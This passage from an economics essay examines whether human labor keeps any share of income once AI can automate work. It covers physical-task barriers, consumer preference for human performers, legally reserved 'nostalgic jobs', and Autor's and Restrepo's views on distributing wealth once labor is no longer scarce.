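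Restrepo counts robots and their energy as part of the compute bill, so in his model a difficult physical task is expensive to automate but not impossible. In the short paper *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Marc Bara (2025) instead assumes that machines can never do some essential physical task at any cost. If people spend a fixed share of income on physical work, labor keeps that share forever. With the elasticity of 0.5 used earlier, labor's share would approach 100 percent as capital grew.

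In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, and compute grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years, leaving labor with half of all income, and physical work after about 92 years, leaving it with almost nothing. The example has only about half a million full-time workers, so a real economy would take longer. But labor's share would still fall to almost nothing unless some work required infinite compute or compute stopped growing. Bara wrongly says that Restrepo assumes all tasks take the same amount of compute to automate, when Restrepo lets the amounts differ without limit.

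It is hard to argue that this kind of barrier would be permanent, since human bodies already do the work with modest amounts of energy. But it could plausibly last for decades, which would matter enormously to anyone working today. During that time, electricians and nurses would complement machines, and their pay would depend on how many displaced office workers could learn to do those jobs.

Some customers want a human to do the work even when a machine could do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators pay to see people compete although a machine could run faster than any sprinter. Chess players still draw large audiences decades after computers surpassed them. If customers spent a steady 5 percent of their income on such services, workers would receive at least roughly that share of national income, and their total pay would grow along with the economy. In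 that case, the fourth step of Autor's argument would still hold after general AI.

We don't know how much people would spend this way. Restrepo doubts that the preference for humans is very strong where the result matters. He asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch." He also suspects that few people would insist on a human therapist if an AI one were always available and knew them perfectly. His examples are persuasive for medicine but less so for a wedding, a concert or a football match. Such work may also reward a few stars and leave most people with little, as professional sport and chess already do.

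Society may keep human judges, legislators and priests because it wants a person to answer for the decisions. Korinek and Suh call jobs reserved for people in this way "nostalgic jobs." A law requiring a human can have a large economic effect because it keeps b, the automated share of tasks, below 1. In the earlier table, reserving the last 1 percent of tasks raises the labor share from 0.01 to 50 percent when capital is plentiful.

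The rule also reduces output more as capital grows. With 10,000 units of capital, reserving that 1 percent halves output. Korinek and Suh calculate the pace of automation that would maximize wage growth in their twenty-year scenario. At that pace, wages keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had. Governments would face growing pressure to relax such a rule, especially if other countries had no equivalent. Korinek and Suh also expect some of the moral case for the rule to weaken. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer and more consistent than human ones, it would be harder to justify keeping human judges.

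Laws can also require a person without creating much work. If one lawyer may sign ten thousand AI-drafted contracts, the signatures are legally required but provide work for almost nobody. To support many jobs, a rule would have to require people's time or attention as well as their signatures.

Of the four reasons, a preference for people seems the most likely to survive very capable machines, because better machines don't by themselves remove it. It could hold up wages for the whole workforce only if people spent a substantial part of a much larger income on one another's time. Thompson and colleagues also note that output could keep growing even if machines didn't do every task, as long as they could do enough of them. So some work could remain for people permanently even if most income goes to the owners of machines.

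### Distribution and scarcity

Autor considered this case briefly at the end of his 2015 essay. If automation made human labor superfluous, he wrote, "our chief economic problem will be one of distribution, not of scarcity." In a market economy, most people live by selling skills that are valuable because they are scarce. If machines made those skills abundant, society would have enormous wealth but no settled way of deciding who should get it.

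In the last row of the earlier table, output is 10,001 and the workers earn 1. A tax of only 1 percent on the income from capital would bring in 100, enough to raise their income about a hundredfold. But these workers would have almost no economic bargaining power with which to demand the tax. Autor did not expect sharing to be easy, since history suggested to him that perceived scarcity and conflict over distribution persist even in rich societies.

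Earlier in the essay, Autor discussed Karl Marx's fear that automation would impoverish workers by removing the demand for their labor. He pointed out that this can't really happen in the simplest economic models, because the workers also own the capital, but conceded that a small group might own it instead. He cited models by Jeffrey Sachs, Laurence Kotlikoff and others in which a burst of robot productivity enriches one generation of owners, who consume the gains and leave the young with poorer prospects. A suitable tax on capital would make everybody better off in those models, so Autor considered bad government the main threat.

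Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He suggests either paying everyone an income out of the gains or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing what it earns. He also worries that people would no longer feel needed, which money would not repair. Workers today know that others depend on them, because the economy would collapse if half of them stopped working, but in the economy he describes nobody would miss them.

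In 2015 Autor did not think the world was close to this problem. He thought the evidence favored the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who had written during the automation scare of the 1960s that the world's economic problems were "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance." Simon thought worrying about automation took attention away from real problems.

This was a reasonable judgment on the evidence available then. But Simon had limited his claim to "this generation and the next," and those two generations, counted from 1966, have largely passed. Autor extended the judgment because he believed machines were still far from doing most of what people do. It still holds for today's economy, because poverty, illness and expensive housing remain problems of scarcity for most of the world. But it doesn't answer a question Autor himself had raised, which is how people would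 get an income if their labor stopped being scarce.
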